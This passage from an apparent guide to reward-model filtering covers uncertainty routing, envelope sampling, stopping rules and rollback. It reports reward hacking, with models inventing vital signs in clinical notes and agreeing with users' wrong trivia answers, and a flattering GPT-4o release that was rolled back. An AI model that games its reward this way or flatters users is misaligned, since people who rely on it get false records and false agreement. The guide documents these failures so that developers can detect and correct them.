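The filter can also send uncertain cases to a better judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model that compares two responses directly and whose uncertainty estimate is higher for pairs unlike its training data. The model was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs, and also led to better results in online training.

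Uncertainty about a single reward-model score is hard to interpret because the scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant. Comparing two replies to the same prompt avoids this problem, but a developer who filters one logged reply per prompt would have to generate a second one for comparison.

The stronger judge is much slower, so the developer has to limit how often the filter uses it. Dropping uncertain replies takes less compute, but it would remove unusual prompts and narrow the training data. Abstention also won't catch flattery if the reward model has learned from its training data to prefer it with confidence.

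#### Choosing which outputs experts should label

Envelope sampling doesn't soften the filter. It helps the developer find reward-model errors before selection makes them common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, train a trial model against the current judge, collect expert labels on a sample of its outputs, revise the judge, and then train the real model from the original starting point. The sample gives extra weight to the trial model's rarer outputs. If the trial model produces an output with probability s, its weight in the sample is proportional to

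s / (s + (1 − s) × e^(−βσ))

where β is the strength of optimization and σ is the largest error the developer allows for in the judge's score of that output. With βσ = 3, two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10% would make up 59% and 41% of the sample.

In a test on clinical notes, the judge rewarded complete documentation, and models learned to invent vital signs. A stronger language model labelled eight notes in place of physicians, and the researchers used these to rewrite the judge's instructions. The share of the trained model's notes with three or more invented vital signs was 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original model and 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. The original model's own rate was 1.6%.

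In a second test, the user suggested a wrong answer to each trivia question, and the judge rewarded agreement. Optimizing against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, but 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. Collecting every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it.

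The main drawback is the extra training run against a judge that may be badly wrong, and sampling can reject many outputs for each one it accepts. The theory assumes the judge is close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify. Dandapanthula and colleagues ran the process only once, so its benefit over several rounds is untested. A developer who can't train a trial model can still have experts label the top thousandth of the current log, which applies a similar idea.

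### When to stop

The approver should set the stopping rules before seeing a round's results, because a rising score and happy users make it tempting to continue. Any of these results should stop the loop:

- People rate the kept outputs no better than the whole scored batch.
- An independent measure falls by more than its margin of error while the score rises.
- A feature such as flattery exceeds a limit set in advance on the new model's outputs.
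- The running total reaches its budget.

Some developers, including Meta, also limit how often the reward model may score a new version above the old one, but the right limit is uncertain.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that stops training when the score on an independent evaluation falls twice in a row, then keeps the best earlier version. In a simulation with both overoptimizing and healthy runs, the rule caught 99% of the overoptimizing runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point wrongly stopped 64.5% of the healthy runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the overoptimizing ones. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

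These figures are probably too optimistic for repeated filtering. The healthy runs in the simulation kept improving to the end, but quality in a real loop often levels off. When it does, three noisy measurements will be in descending order by chance one time in six. By the second decline in a row, the service would also have already released a worse version. It is safer to hold back a new version after one decline larger than the margin, test it again on new prompts, and release it only if the decline disappears.

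### What to roll back

Returning to earlier weights fixes the deployed model, but it does not fix the data and the reward model that caused the problem. The right response depends on which check failed.

| Problem | Weights | Stored data | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs found before training | Keep the current version | Remove similar outputs and audit again | Retrain if it overrates them |
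| Score rises but quality falls | Restore the best earlier version | Remove the round's kept outputs from training | Retrain before filtering again |
| A skill declines although the kept outputs are good | Restore the best earlier version | Add older examples of the skill | Keep |
| Selection budget used up | Keep the best version | Keep | Retrain on new comparisons before any further round |

Restoring stored weights takes time. After releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good and the only evidence comes from expert testers.

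The goblin problem shows why the data needs attention too. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress these mentions. Deleting every reply that contains a suspicious word would have been too crude, since most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

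To make such a cleanup possible, the developer should store each output with its full prompt, its score, and the versions of the language model and reward model used. After a rollback, the developer can find every later training set that contains outputs from the withdrawn version, including sets where its replies appear in the conversation history. Human comparisons of those outputs are worth keeping as training data for the next reward model, because they identify replies the old one overrated.
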